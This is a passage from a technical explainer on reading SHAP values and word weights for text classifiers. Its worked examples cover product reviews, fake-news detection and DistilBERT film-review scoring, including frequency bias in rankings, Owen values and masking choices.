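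The weight is a compromise between two uses of the word. A review that complains of "problems with the latch" gets the same +1.10 as one that reports "no problems", although most reviews of the first kind are negative. The classifier can still be accurate, because a complaint usually contains other words, such as "broke" or "refund", that outweigh the +1.10. Setting the weight to zero would stop the word from hurting in the 50 negative reviews, but also from helping in the 150 positive ones. Qu and colleagues showed participants only words whose removal made the classifier significantly less accurate.

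### Dependence, prediction and cause

A red bar for "problems" invites three different claims:

- The classifier's score depends on the word.
- The word predicts positive reviews in the data.
- The word expresses satisfaction, or brings it about.

People often confuse claims about a model with claims about the data. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) points out that when someone calls a feature important, it is not always clear whether they are describing the model or the process that generated the data.

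The chart supports only the claim about the score. For these classifiers, each bar is the word's weight times the difference between the word's value and its average value, so if a bar is not zero, changing that word's value while keeping the others fixed would change the score.

The counts in the table show that "problems" predicts positive reviews in the invented training set. Its bar can't show this, because a word with no relation to the label can also have a long bar. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) proves this with two small examples, one of which is easy to adapt to reviews. Suppose a shop sells lamps from a brand called "Bad Moon", and half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones mention the brand once. Every negative review also uses "bad" once as a complaint, and no positive review does. A classifier can then separate the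 labels perfectly by starting at +2, subtracting 4 for each "bad" and adding 4 for each "moon".

| Review | Count of "bad" | Count of "moon" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, no brand name | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| positive, with brand name | 1 | 1 | +2 |
| negative, no brand name | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| negative, with brand name | 2 | 1 | −2 |

"Moon" appears in exactly half of the reviews with each label, so on its own it doesn't indicate whether a review is positive. Yet it contributes 4 × (1 − 0.5) = +2 in every review that names the brand, because the classifier uses it to cancel the "bad" in the brand name. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. SHAP's alternative calculation, which takes correlations into account, still gives "moon" +1 in a positive review that names the brand.

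One could reply that SHAP values are meant to describe the model, not the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version of the calculation depends on whether the user cares about the model or the data. Haufe and colleagues object that people use the charts to check a classifier against their own knowledge, which assumes that a word with a bar is related to the label. A reader who sees a long bar for "moon" might conclude that the classifier has learned nonsense and remove the word. With only "bad" left, the classifier could not tell a positive review that names the brand from a negative one that doesn't, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

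The example also limits the sense in which the score depends on a word. In this shop's real reviews, "Bad" and "Moon" always appear together and their effects cancel, so the average score is the same whether or not the brand name appears. The two words affect the score only when an edit removes one and leaves the other.

A word can also predict the label without getting a bar. This happened to "Bruce" in the earlier example, where the classifier gave all the weight to "Willis".

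The claim about meaning or cause needs another kind of evidence. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* notes that machine learning replaces the question of what conveys a document's sentiment with the question of which documents are likely to have a positive label. The word "problems" helps predict a positive label, but the buyer conveys satisfaction with the whole phrase "no problems".

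The buyer's experience causes both the star rating and the words in the review. A seller who persuaded customers to write "problems" more often would therefore raise the classifier's scores without making anyone happier with the product.

SHAP's own documentation warns about this mistake. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers and trained a model to predict which would renew a subscription. According to the SHAP values, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. But Dillon and colleagues had written the simulation so that reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one made renewal less likely. The model had picked up the effect of a factor missing from its data, how much a customer needed the product. Customers with a greater need used the product more, ran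 into more bugs, were more likely to report them, and renewed more often. The pattern is useful for forecasting revenue, but adding bugs to the product would reduce renewals.

### What helped people understand the odd words

Qu and colleagues tested three ways of explaining a surprising word with 300 people recruited online. The first was a pie chart of the positive and negative training reviews that contained the word. The second was a list of 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contained it. The third was a short list of typical phrases for each label, such as "no more problems" and "problems since".

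Before this test, the participants judged 600 words by intuition alone, with five people judging each word. Qu and colleagues also asked BART, a language model, whether each word sounded positive or negative. Its answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the participants' answers, so a program could probably flag many of the bars that would puzzle a reader.

In the main test, each participant saw four odd words, with one of the explanations, a combination of two, or none. They chose a direction for each word, described situations in which someone would use it that way, and decided whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Participants with no explanation chose the right direction 50% of the time and got both the direction and the strength right 25% of the time, the same as guessing. The table shows which explanations led to significantly better answers than no explanation.

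| Explanation | Direction | Direction and strength | Valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| reviews | no | yes | yes |
| phrases | yes | no | yes |
| reviews and pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| phrases and pie chart | yes | yes | yes |

The pie chart more or less shows the direction, so it is not surprising that it helped people choose correctly. It didn't help them say why, and they didn't rate the system as more understandable or trustworthy than people with no explanation did. Qu and colleagues worry that numbers alone could lead people to accept a classifier's behaviour without understanding it. Adding phrases to the pie chart helped with all three tasks. Some participants gave perceptive reasons of their own. One wrote that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works", which is close to the explanation for "fit".

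These results probably overstate how well the explanations work as a check on a classifier. Every word in the main test was strong evidence, so "yes" was always the correct answer about strength, and an explanation that merely made people more willing to agree would have improved their scores. The test also left out words with accidental weights, so it can't show whether any of the explanations would help someone reject such a weight.

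### A real pattern or an accident

A classifier overfits when it learns accidents of its training data that don't hold for new texts. These accidents can produce bars identical to the one for "problems". Suppose a word appears in only four training reviews, three positive and one negative. The ratio is again three to one, so without the small constant added to the counts, its weight is again +1.10. If the word has nothing to do with the label, there is a 31% chance that at least three of the four reviews will be positive. Among 1,000 such words, about 310 would look at least this favourable by luck. Luck is not a realistic explanation for "problems", because 150 of the 200 reviews containing it are positive.

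The first step is to check how many training reviews contain the word, and the second is to check whether the ratio is similar in reviews the classifier was not trained on. The third is to read some of the training reviews. A random sample is better for this than the study's phrase lists, because the program that made them picks phrases that BART already rates as clearly positive or negative. The lists could therefore seem to explain a word's weight even when that weight is an accident.

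If the reviews suggest that a phrase is responsible, one can retrain the classifier with pairs of neighbouring words as additional features. In the invented training set, a logistic regression with "problems" as its only feature and no penalty on the weights gives it +1.21. (This is slightly more than ln 3 because reviews without the word lean slightly negative.) When "no problems" becomes a second feature, the weights are:

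| Feature | Single word only | With the pair |
|---|---|---|
| problems | +1.21 | −0.29 |
| no problems | – | +3.58 |

The bar for "problems" has changed colour, and the positive contribution now comes from "no problems". The check works because logistic regression fits all its weights together. Naive Bayes calculates each weight separately, so "problems" would stay at about +1.10 and "no problems" would add another +3.18, counting some of the same evidence twice. Someone who ran this check with naive Bayes could wrongly conclude that the phrase doesn't explain the positive weight on "problems".

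Adding word pairs also improved accuracy on every sentiment dataset Wang and Manning tried. On IMDb film reviews, the accuracy of a support vector machine, another classifier with one weight per feature, rose from 86.95% to 89.16%. Adding groups of three words lowered accuracy slightly.

The check fails if the program removes "no" as a stop word before it forms the pairs. Keeping the stop words usually doesn't hurt accuracy, since Jurafsky and Martin report that removing them doesn't improve most text classifiers. Pairs also miss longer phrases such as "no more problems". A simple remedy, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, is to add the prefix "NOT_" to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark. "No more problems" then produces the feature "NOT_problems", which gets its own weight and bar. This method would still miss "without any problems", because "without" is not among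 the negations they list.

When a word's weight barely changes after retraining, there may be a reason. The negative weight of "fit" comes partly from what satisfied buyers leave out of their reviews, and no phrase in those reviews can account for that part.

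## A fake-news classifier and its ranking of words

"Problems" was a surprising cue, but it reflected how satisfied customers write. Classifiers also learn shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about. A global ranking seems a good place to look for shortcuts, since it covers the whole dataset in one list. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022) made such a ranking for a fake-news classifier that had partly learned to recognise news outlets. Almost no outlet names appeared near the top, and they concluded that SHAP might not be suitable for text. The usual ranking favours common words, which is a simpler explanation for most of what they found.

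### Labels that come from the outlet

The articles came from NELA-GT-2019, a collection of 1.12 million news articles from 260 outlets. Seven fact-checking websites supplied ratings of the outlets, and each article has its outlet's label, so an accurate report from an unreliable outlet is labelled unreliable. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising outlets, without learning what makes news unreliable.

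Bašić and colleagues trained two classifiers on samples of these articles, with equal numbers labelled reliable and unreliable. One was a logistic regression on TF-IDF values, trained on 13,000 articles, with a vocabulary of 30,000 single words, word pairs and three-word groups. The other was DistilBERT, trained on 10,000 articles. They trained each classifier twice, once with a random split of the articles and once with a split in which no outlet appeared in both the training and the test data.

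| Classifier | Random split | New outlets only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.75% | 74.48% |
| DistilBERT | 91.31% | 75.40% |

The drop in accuracy suggests that both classifiers had partly learned to recognise outlets, although it may also reflect new outlets covering different subjects. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, tested this more directly on the 2018 edition of the collection. They shuffled the labels among the outlets, so that an outlet's label had nothing to do with its reliability, and trained RoBERTa, a larger relative of DistilBERT, on the result. RoBERTa could only predict the shuffled labels by recognising the outlets, and it did so for 95.04% of the evaluation articles, compared with 96.94% for the real labels.

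Accuracy on new outlets also depends heavily on which outlets they are. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa averaged 80.36% over five splits, but its accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%. The 0.92-point difference between the two classifiers in the last column of the table is therefore too small to show which one is more accurate on new outlets.

### Two rankings of the same features

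The weights of a logistic regression are known, so Bašić and colleagues could rank its features by the size of their weights and use that as a standard for judging SHAP. For the second ranking, they averaged the absolute SHAP values of each feature over the dataset. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) writes this average as

$$I_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\phi_{ij}|$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the contribution of feature *j* to text *i* and *m* is the number of texts. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so the ranking doesn't show which label a feature counts towards.

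The two rankings agreed most closely for the top 17 features, sharing 10 of them (58.82%). They shared 18 of the top 50. Two random lists of 50 from a vocabulary of 30,000 would usually share none, so this overlap is far more than chance, but the disagreements followed a pattern.

| Feature | Rank by weight | Rank by average absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| tass | 3 | 30 |
| ap | 7 | not in top 50 |
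| natural news | 9 | not in top 50 |
| breitbart | 30 | not in top 50 |
| cnn | 43 | not in top 50 |
| at | 86 | in top 50 |
| in | 179 | in top 50 |
| and | 462 | in top 50 |
| the | 6,557 | in top 50 |

SHAP's top 50 included only one outlet name, "Tass", a Russian news agency. Eight features that name outlets were in the top 50 by weight but not in SHAP's. Of the 32 features found only in SHAP's list, Bašić and colleagues counted 20 as function words, such as "in" and "the", or combinations of them. They took this as evidence that SHAP misses the outlet shortcut and highlights irrelevant words.

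Features other than outlet names may also reveal the outlet. Of the 18 features on both lists, "apos" ranks highest in both. It is probably left over from the HTML code for an apostrophe, which would survive only in articles from certain sites. "Read more", also on both lists, looks like the text of a link. These features may identify an outlet as well as its name does, and SHAP's list includes them.

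Function words could also be traces of the outlet, because outlets differ in style. Bašić and colleagues cite Bozarth and Budak, who found that fake-news classifiers can memorise the writing style of news sources even after the sources' names are removed. An outlet's name, however, may be weak evidence of who published the article. For example, "cnn" could have a large weight because other outlets write about CNN.

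### How frequency affects the ranking

As with the film-review classifier, each contribution is a weight times the difference between a value and its average, so a feature's place in SHAP's ranking depends on

$$I_j=|\beta_j|\times\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j|$$

The ranking by weight uses only the first factor. The second factor, the average distance between the feature's value and its mean, is small for a word that is absent from nearly every text.

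The effect is easiest to see with yes/no features, which are 1 if the word is in the text and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a share *p* of the texts contain the word, so its average value is *p*. Its contribution has size $|\beta|(1-p)$ in those texts and $|\beta|p$ in the rest. The average is

$$p\,|\beta|(1-p)+(1-p)\,|\beta|\,p=2|\beta|\,p(1-p)$$

An outlet's name with a weight of 5 that occurs in 1% of articles scores 2 × 5 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.099. A function word with a weight of 0.5 that occurs in half of them scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The function word ranks higher even though its weight is a tenth as large. The name would need a weight of 12.6 to match that score, enough to multiply the odds by about 300,000 wherever it appears.

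The two lists rank words by different quantities, so neither can be used to check whether the other is right. A word's weight is the amount by which the score changes when the word appears. Its average absolute SHAP value is the typical size of its contribution across the dataset. The outlet's name can have a large weight but a small average because 99% of the articles don't contain it.

A low average is also a poor reason to discard a feature. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) propose randomly permuting each column of the data before averaging, so that the average covers combinations of values that may not occur in the data. They prove that a small average then justifies removing the feature. But permuting a column doesn't change how often a word occurs, so in this example the outlet's name would still score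 0.099. Removing it would make little difference on average but a difference of 5 in the articles that contain it.

### The assumptions behind the comparison

The classifier in the study used TF-IDF values instead of yes/no features, which changes the comparison. With scikit-learn's default settings and 13,000 articles, the rarity factor is 5.6 for a word in 1% of articles and 1.7 for a word in half of them. If both words kept the same weights and occurred once in each article that contains them, the outlet's name would be ahead by about 30%. But function words tend to be repeated, which raises their values. If the function word occurred twice in each article that contains it, it would be ahead by about 50%.

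The yes/no formula doesn't work for "the". Nearly every article contains the word, so *p* is close to 1 and the formula gives a score near zero. "The" can still rank high because its TF-IDF value varies from article to article. Suppose that value is on average 0.06 from its mean, while an outlet's name has a value of 0.07 in 1% of articles and 0 in the rest. The average distance for the name is only 0.0014, so "the" would outrank the name even with a fortieth of the name's weight.

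The argument also depends on how Bašić and colleagues computed the SHAP values, but they don't name the explainer they used for the logistic regression. Their list includes word pairs such as "said the", so the explainer must have treated the TF-IDF columns as features rather than masking tokens in the text. Scikit-learn produces these columns as a sparse table, which stores only the non-zero values. If they passed the table in that format, SHAP's LinearExplainer would have used the formula above, the only version it supports for sparse tables. A sampling method such as KernelSHAP, with the same background data, would have estimated the same values with some error.

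The background data could have pushed outlet names further down the ranking. If the program used SHAP's default sample of 100 articles, a name found in 1% of articles had a 37% chance of being missing from the sample. If it was missing, its score would fall from 0.099 to 0.05.

### One word at the top for both labels

Bašić and colleagues also doubted SHAP because, in several cases, the same word was the top contributor towards "reliable" in one article and towards "unreliable" in another. They call this impossible for the logistic regression. But it can happen because a word's bar changes direction when the word is absent, as with "bad" in the film reviews. It would be impossible if a contribution were the weight times the value, since TF-IDF values are never negative.

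Suppose the score is the log-odds of "unreliable", and "said" is a yes/no feature with a weight of −2 that occurs in 60% of articles. It contributes −2 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.8 to an article that contains it and −2 × (0 − 0.6) = +1.2 to one that doesn't. If every other contribution is smaller than 0.8 in magnitude, "said" is the top contributor towards "reliable" in the first article and towards "unreliable" in the second. So a correct calculation can produce what Bašić and colleagues saw.

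They also read several dozen SHAP explanations of DistilBERT's predictions. Function words were again prominent, and in one article 10 of the top 20 features were punctuation marks. There were no weights to compare the explanations with, so it's unclear whether the explanations were wrong or DistilBERT did respond to punctuation, perhaps because outlets punctuate differently.

### Rankings that would reveal the outlets

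The result changes if one summarises the same contributions differently. For the two invented yes/no words, the summaries are:

| Summary | Outlet's name | Function word |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute contribution | 0.099 | 0.25 |
| Sum over 10,000 articles | 990 | 2,500 |
| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Largest absolute contribution | 4.95 | 0.25 |
| Average over articles containing the word | 4.95 | 0.25 |

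In a table of word counts, the sum always gives the same order as the average, because every feature has a contribution to every text. In explanations of language models, a token has a contribution only where it occurs, so the two orders can differ. SHAP's *text plot* sums the absolute contributions of each token over ten film reviews and notes that "a" ranks high partly because it is so common. "A" also ranks high because SHAP often gives a whole passage one joint value and then, for the ranking, divides it equally among the tokens. In one review, a passage of 82 tokens had a joint value of +1.306, so each token in it, including every "a", received about +0.016.

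The standard deviation ranks the outlet's name first because squaring gives large contributions more influence. *InstaSHAP* (2025) suggests using the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, to check whether a feature matters anywhere in the data, since a contribution of zero in one case doesn't mean the model ignores the feature. In the example, the name's lead is only two to one, and it would disappear if the name occurred in fewer than about 0.25% of articles.

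SHAP's *beeswarm plot* can rank features by their maximum effect instead of their average, which helps find features with large effects in individual cases. For each feature, the plot shows one dot per case rather than a single number. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows why this helps, using a model of mortality risk trained on 14,407 people. Many medical measurements had low average importance but greatly raised the predicted risk for some people, who appeared as long tails in the plot. A ranking by average would have hidden these effects, just as it hides the effect of an outlet's name.

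Ranking by the maximum lets a single text decide a word's rank. Averaging over the texts that contain the word is less sensitive to one odd article, but a rare word's average still depends on only a few texts. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) describes the trade-off for anchors, another method, which picks out a few words that are enough to fix a prediction. Dividing the number of times a word is an anchor by the number of times it occurs gives a word that occurred once, as an anchor, about the same score as a common word that is nearly always an anchor. Without the division, stop words rise in the ranking even if they are only occasionally anchors.

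To detect the outlet shortcut, it is probably best to average each word's contribution over the articles that contain it, and to rank only words that occur in some minimum number of articles, say 50 out of 10,000. One can then check how many outlets each high-ranking word comes from. If nearly all the articles with "apos" come from a handful of sites, the word is a trace of those sites, whatever its meaning. This check is easy because NELA-GT-2019 records the outlet of every article, and it finds traces that a reader looking only for names would miss.

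A ranking by weight can also reveal biases in a dataset. Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on headlines from FakeNewsNet, another collection of news articles, and found "brad", "pitt" and "jenner" among the five words that counted most towards "unreliable". They traced this to fact-checking websites, whose unreliable articles were mostly celebrity gossip. The top five words for "reliable" included "at" and "the", so function words can also rank high by weight.

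SHAP rankings have exposed shortcuts in classifiers. González Silot, Montoro-Montarroso and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, examined a RoBERTa classifier of tweets about COVID-19. Their first ranking included pieces of the placeholder for web addresses. After they removed such material and retrained the classifier, "Rwanda", "Tanzania", "Netflix" and "Nicaragua" ranked high. These names were rare in the data, and some appeared mostly under one label.

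The second ranking is a sum according to its caption but an average according to the text, so it isn't clear which one brought the names to the top. An average over only the tweets containing each name would explain the result more easily, since a sum puts rare words at a disadvantage.

González Silot and colleagues then replaced names with their categories, such as "location", and retrained again. They repeated the experiment with three datasets, training on each in turn and testing on the other two. The average F1 score over the six tests, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 37 to 57, and five of the six improved. The gain supports their suspicion that the classifier had relied on shortcuts, though guessing would score about 50. They had also removed hashtags, web addresses and usernames, so replacing the names accounts for only part of the gain.

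Even a good ranking of single words can understate a shortcut spread over many words. Suppose 100 outlets each publish 1% of the articles, and every article names its own outlet and no other. Half of the names have a weight of +5 and the other half −5. Each name scores 0.099 on its own, below the function word's 0.25. But the contributions of all 100 names, summed before taking absolute values, total +5 or −5 in every article, so the group scores 5, twenty times the function word's score.

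## A film review scored by a transformer

A transformer has no fixed weight for each word, unlike a word-count classifier, because its response to a word depends on the rest of the text. SHAP's page on text plots explains how DistilBERT, the small language model from the six-word example, scores whole IMDb reviews. This version was trained to classify sentiment on SST-2, a collection of short film-review excerpts.

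One of the reviews defends a Mel Brooks comedy. The writer calls it underrated, admits that it is flawed and many of its jokes fall flat, then adds, "But still, this film is very lovable". SHAP's page shows the contributions as coloured text and as a force plot. The table below arranges them as a ten-row waterfall.

| Bar | Tokens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| But | 1 | +2.490 |
| lovable | 2 | +2.385 |
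| impressive | 1 | +2.222 |
| is (before "truly impressive") | 1 | +1.676 |
| still, | 2 | +1.319 |
| Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either. | 13 | +0.977 |
| society | 1 | −0.958 |
| Many of the jokes fall flat. | 7 | −0.775 |
| this film | 2 | −0.684 |
| 16 other bars | 118 | −2.847 |

The scores are the log-odds that the review is positive. The chart starts at −2.171, a probability of 10%, and ends at 3.633, or 97%. The red bars add up to 12.154 and the blue ones to −6.349, for a net change of +5.805 from start to end. The combined row is the longest bar, so a reader who looks only at the named rows would miss much of the evidence against the film.

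### Masking one piece at a time

To score the review without some of its tokens, SHAP replaces them with the tokenizer's mask token. This token was also used in DistilBERT's general training, when the model was trained to predict hidden words. Each combination of hidden tokens produces one masked text, and SHAP does not average over background data.

The review has 148 tokens and therefore about 4 × 10⁴⁴ combinations. SHAP's Partition explainer tests only a few of them, chosen with a tree that joins neighbouring tokens into pairs, phrases and longer passages. An older copy of the code, SHAP's *_partition.py*, contains the procedure. With the option `fixed_context=1`, which this example uses, it works roughly as follows:

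1. The program scores the full review and the review with every token masked.
2. It splits the review in two at the top of the tree and scores it with each half masked in turn.
3. It takes the piece that changed the score most when masked, splits that piece in two, and masks each part in turn while the rest of the review stays in place.
4. It repeats this until it reaches single tokens or runs out of evaluations. A piece that it hasn't split by then keeps one joint value.

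The number of evaluations seems to have determined how detailed the charts are. SHAP's page has charts for four reviews, which range from 148 to 557 tokens, but every chart has 23 to 25 bars. Each split takes two evaluations, so the program apparently stopped after about 50 evaluations. The older copy of the code allows 500 by default, and about 300 would have been enough to split the Brooks review into single tokens.

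Splitting the most influential pieces first is efficient, but it can miss passages in which praise and criticism cancel. Masking such a passage barely changes the score, so the program leaves it until last. In another review, a passage of 157 tokens has a single bar of −0.086. Its words may all have little effect on the score, or some may have large effects that offset each other.

### Owen values

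Calculating over a tree like this produces Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. The average covers only the orders of arrival in which the members of a group arrive together, rather than all orders. According to *TextGenSHAP* (2023), Owen introduced the idea in 1977 for two levels, and Winter later extended it to more. SHAP's documentation calls its multi-level version recursive Owen values, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* gives "Winter values" as another name.

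According to SHAP's *Exact explainer*, exact Shapley values for *M* features require 2ᴹ evaluations, while Owen values on a balanced tree require on the order of *M*². For 148 tokens, *M*² is about 22,000. The option used here reduces the number of evaluations to about 300 by testing each piece only while the rest of the text is present, but the results are no longer Owen values in general.

The earlier example of "not bad" shows the difference. Its scores were 0 with neither word, −0.5 for "not" alone, −2 for "bad" alone and +1 for both. Suppose the text is "not bad overall" and the tree joins "bad" and "overall" first. The word "overall" never changes the score.

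Masking "not" alone lowers the score by 3, and masking "bad" alone lowers it by 1.5. These effects add up to 4.5, but the whole text scores only 1, because both effects include the interaction of 3.5. The program corrects the total by recording −3.5 for the whole text, which it then has to divide among the tokens.

| Method | not | bad | overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen values | +1.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
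| One context, sharing in halves | +1.25 | +0.63 | −0.88 |
| One context, sharing by number of tokens | +1.83 | +0.33 | −1.17 |

Both versions of the shortcut give "overall" a long blue bar even though the word doesn't affect the score, which violates the dummy property. The bar appears because the tree grouped "overall" with "bad", and that group received a share of the −3.5. If the tree had joined "not" and "bad" first, all three rows would have shown the Owen values.

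SHAP's code contains both ways of sharing joint effects. The older explainer code divides them in proportion to the number of tokens when it calculates a value for each token. A copy of the text-plot code on Hugging Face divides them in half at each level. A word can therefore have different bars in two plots of the same explanation. Without `fixed_context=1`, SHAP averages over both contexts at each split, which gives Owen values if it has enough evaluations to finish.

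### What "But" at the top can mean

The longest bar in the Brooks review belongs to "But", a word with no sentiment of its own. A plausible explanation is that reviews often give their verdict after "but", and DistilBERT learned to give more weight to what follows the word. The bar would then reflect the word's role in this passage, where "But" raises the score because praise follows it. The same word would lower the score in "lovable, but the jokes fall flat".

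Some of the bar for "But" may also come from effects it shares with other words. The bar combines the change in score when only "But" is masked with a share of the joint effect of every larger group of words that contains it, and the chart doesn't separate the two. If the whole +2.490 came from the word alone, masking it would lower the log-odds from 3.63 to 1.14 and the probability from 97% to 76%. One evaluation of the model would check this. Replacing "But" with "And" would test more directly whether the contrast matters.

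Other bars also depend on position. "Is" gets +1.676 before "truly impressive" but +0.484 before "very lovable", while "truly" gets −0.004. The review's other "but" shares one bar with the rest of the 13-token sentence about *The Fisher King*, a film the writer compares with this one. Dividing that bar equally among the sentence's tokens would give this "but" +0.075, about a thirtieth of the first one's value.

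### Equal shares for 82 tokens

Dividing a group's value equally is more misleading for long passages. The 82-token passage mentioned earlier, from a review of the cartoon comedy *Bromwell High*, contains "insightful", "pathetic" and "pettiness" and ends with two rows of nine dots. With equal shares, "insightful" and "pathetic" both receive +0.016.

The 18 dots are separate tokens and would together receive +0.29, almost twice the longest red bar outside the passage (+0.153 for "other programs about school life"). The calculation gives no evidence that DistilBERT responds to the dots, because the program apparently never masked any part of the passage separately. A single bar for the whole passage would be accurate, and running more evaluations could show which of its words matter.

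### A bar for text the classifier never received

A longer review on SHAP's page shows a more serious problem. Its groups add up to 557 tokens, but the example's scoring function cuts every text off at 500, including a marker at each end, so DistilBERT never receives the last 59 tokens of the review. The chart still shows a bar of +1.159 for the final 35-token passage, which begins "Maybe they should give it to the homeless".

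Masking that passage can't change the score of the full review, so its bar must come from the sharing of joint effects, like the bar for "overall" in the small example. A reader would naturally take the bar as evidence that the reviewer's closing appeal made the classifier's output more favourable.

The review is largely sympathetic, but DistilBERT gives it only a 1.6% chance of being positive. The longest bar in the chart is −2.169 for "Stinks", and "Life" contributes −1.711. *Life Stinks* is the title of the film, so the classifier may have scored the title as criticism. Replacing the title with a neutral one and scoring the review again would test this.

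### The base value is not neutral

DistilBERT gives the Brooks review only a 10% chance of being positive when every token is masked, even though the masked text expresses no opinion. Red bars can therefore outweigh blue ones in a review classified as negative. For instance, if the bars added up to +2, the chart would end at −0.17, a 46% probability of being positive.

One cannot assume a neutral base value for other transformers either. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) reports that a model that averages over its tokens before classifying did not score all labels equally when the input was completely masked. The method needed an extra correction before the averaging step. The six-word review started from zero only because of the subtraction described earlier.

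The base value also varies between reviews.

| Review | Tokens | Base value | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks review in the table above | 148 | −2.171 | 10% |
| another favourable review of a Brooks film | 190 | −2.184 | 10% |
| *Bromwell High* | 198 | −2.165 | 10% |
| long review of *Life Stinks* | 557 | −0.723 | 33% |

Once every token is masked, the reviews differ only in length. The function adds padding tokens to any text shorter than 500 tokens, and DistilBERT processes the padding along with the text. The three shorter reviews contain hundreds of padding tokens, while the masked version of the long one probably fills all 500 positions. That would explain why the long review's base value is so different.

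The long review's chart starts at −0.72 and ends at −4.13, so its bars add up to −3.41. If it had started at −2.17 like the others, they would total −1.96. More than two fifths of the total is due to a starting point that has nothing to do with what the reviewer wrote. Readers can compare the final scores of two reviews, but comparing their bar totals or individual bar lengths requires first checking that the base values are similar.

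### Different ways to remove a word

Mask tokens are one way to represent missing text. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) used padding tokens, and *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) used the token for unknown words. One could also delete the word or replace it with another. The choice affects what the classifier receives when, for example, "flat" is removed from the sentence about the jokes.

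| Method | Text the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Mask token | Many of the jokes fall (mask). |
| Deletion | Many of the jokes fall. |
| Plausible replacement | Many of the jokes fall short. |
| Word from another review | Many of the jokes fall camera. |

A placeholder keeps the word's position and shows that something is missing, but the result is not a sentence anyone would write. The classifier's sentiment training data probably included few or no such texts, so a change in the score may partly reflect the unusual input. Deletion can produce normal sentences, but it shortens the text and may reverse its meaning, as when deleting "not" turns "its not crap" into "its crap".

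Replacing words with samples from other texts can introduce a different kind of error. In *GrammarSHAP*, Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues (2022) found that the samples sometimes inserted the separator token, which marks the end of a text. This changed the apparent length of the sentence, and the separator received a large contribution. Switching to mask tokens removed the problem and made their program about 60 times faster, because it no longer had to score each combination with many replacements.

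Plausible replacements keep the text natural, but the surrounding words can reveal the missing word. After "many of the jokes fall", a language model would probably suggest "flat" again, or "short", which means much the same. The score would then barely change, and "flat" would get almost no bar even if the classifier depends on it. This is reasonable if the chart is meant to show what a reader could infer without the word, but it hides the word's effect if the chart is meant to show what the classifier uses.

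The choice between being true to the model and being true to the data also arose with "Bruce" and "Willis". Separating words that belong together produces unnatural inputs, while keeping them together mixes one word's contribution with what its neighbours imply. SHAP presents the tree as a partial solution, because the total for a group of related words doesn't depend on what happens when the program separates them. This only helps if the tree puts the related words in one group. The tree joins neighbours, so it can't keep "lovable" together with similar praise several sentences later.

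A person can also write the reference text. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) did this for FinBERT, a language model for financial text, with scores from −1 to 1. It compared a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter, which scored about 0.94, with a bland reference sentence about a financial statement for the year, which scored about −0.04. "Strong" had no counterpart in the reference and contributed +0.95. Replacing "financial statement" with "earnings" contributed +0.05, and replacing "for this year" with "for this quarter" contributed −0.02.

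This solves two problems, because the reference is close to neutral and the mixed sentences remain fairly natural. The method, which Chen and Guo take from Sundararajan and Najmi, also guarantees that a phrase can't get a negative contribution if it scores at least as high as its replacement in every context, though the shortcut in the "not bad overall" example breaks that guarantee. But someone has to write a suitable reference for every text, which is difficult for a long review. Any phrase that appears in both versions also gets zero whether or not the classifier uses it, which is why "The company reported" got no contribution.

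No removal method gives bars that are correct in every sense, so a chart is worth repeating with another method. If "But" stays at the top whether the program deletes it, masks it or replaces it with "And", the result is much less likely to be an artefact of the placeholder.

### Random seeds and running times

Many programs randomly choose which combinations to score, so running them again can change the bars. Yang and colleagues measured this on 500 Yelp reviews, using a version of BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives. They ran each method with five random seeds and compared the token rankings.

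| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Shared tokens in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 |

With 200 samples, two runs on the same review typically had only one of their top five tokens in common. Even with 8,000 samples, the top fives differed by more than one token. Each of the 25 samples in the last row is a complete ordering of the review's tokens and requires one evaluation per token added, so a review of 150 tokens would need about 3,750 evaluations.

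Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, although the rankings were somewhat more stable. On both datasets, stability was already noticeably worse at 20 tokens and tended to fall further as texts grew longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few words or phrases can have large effects, and that a small sample may miss the combinations that reveal them.

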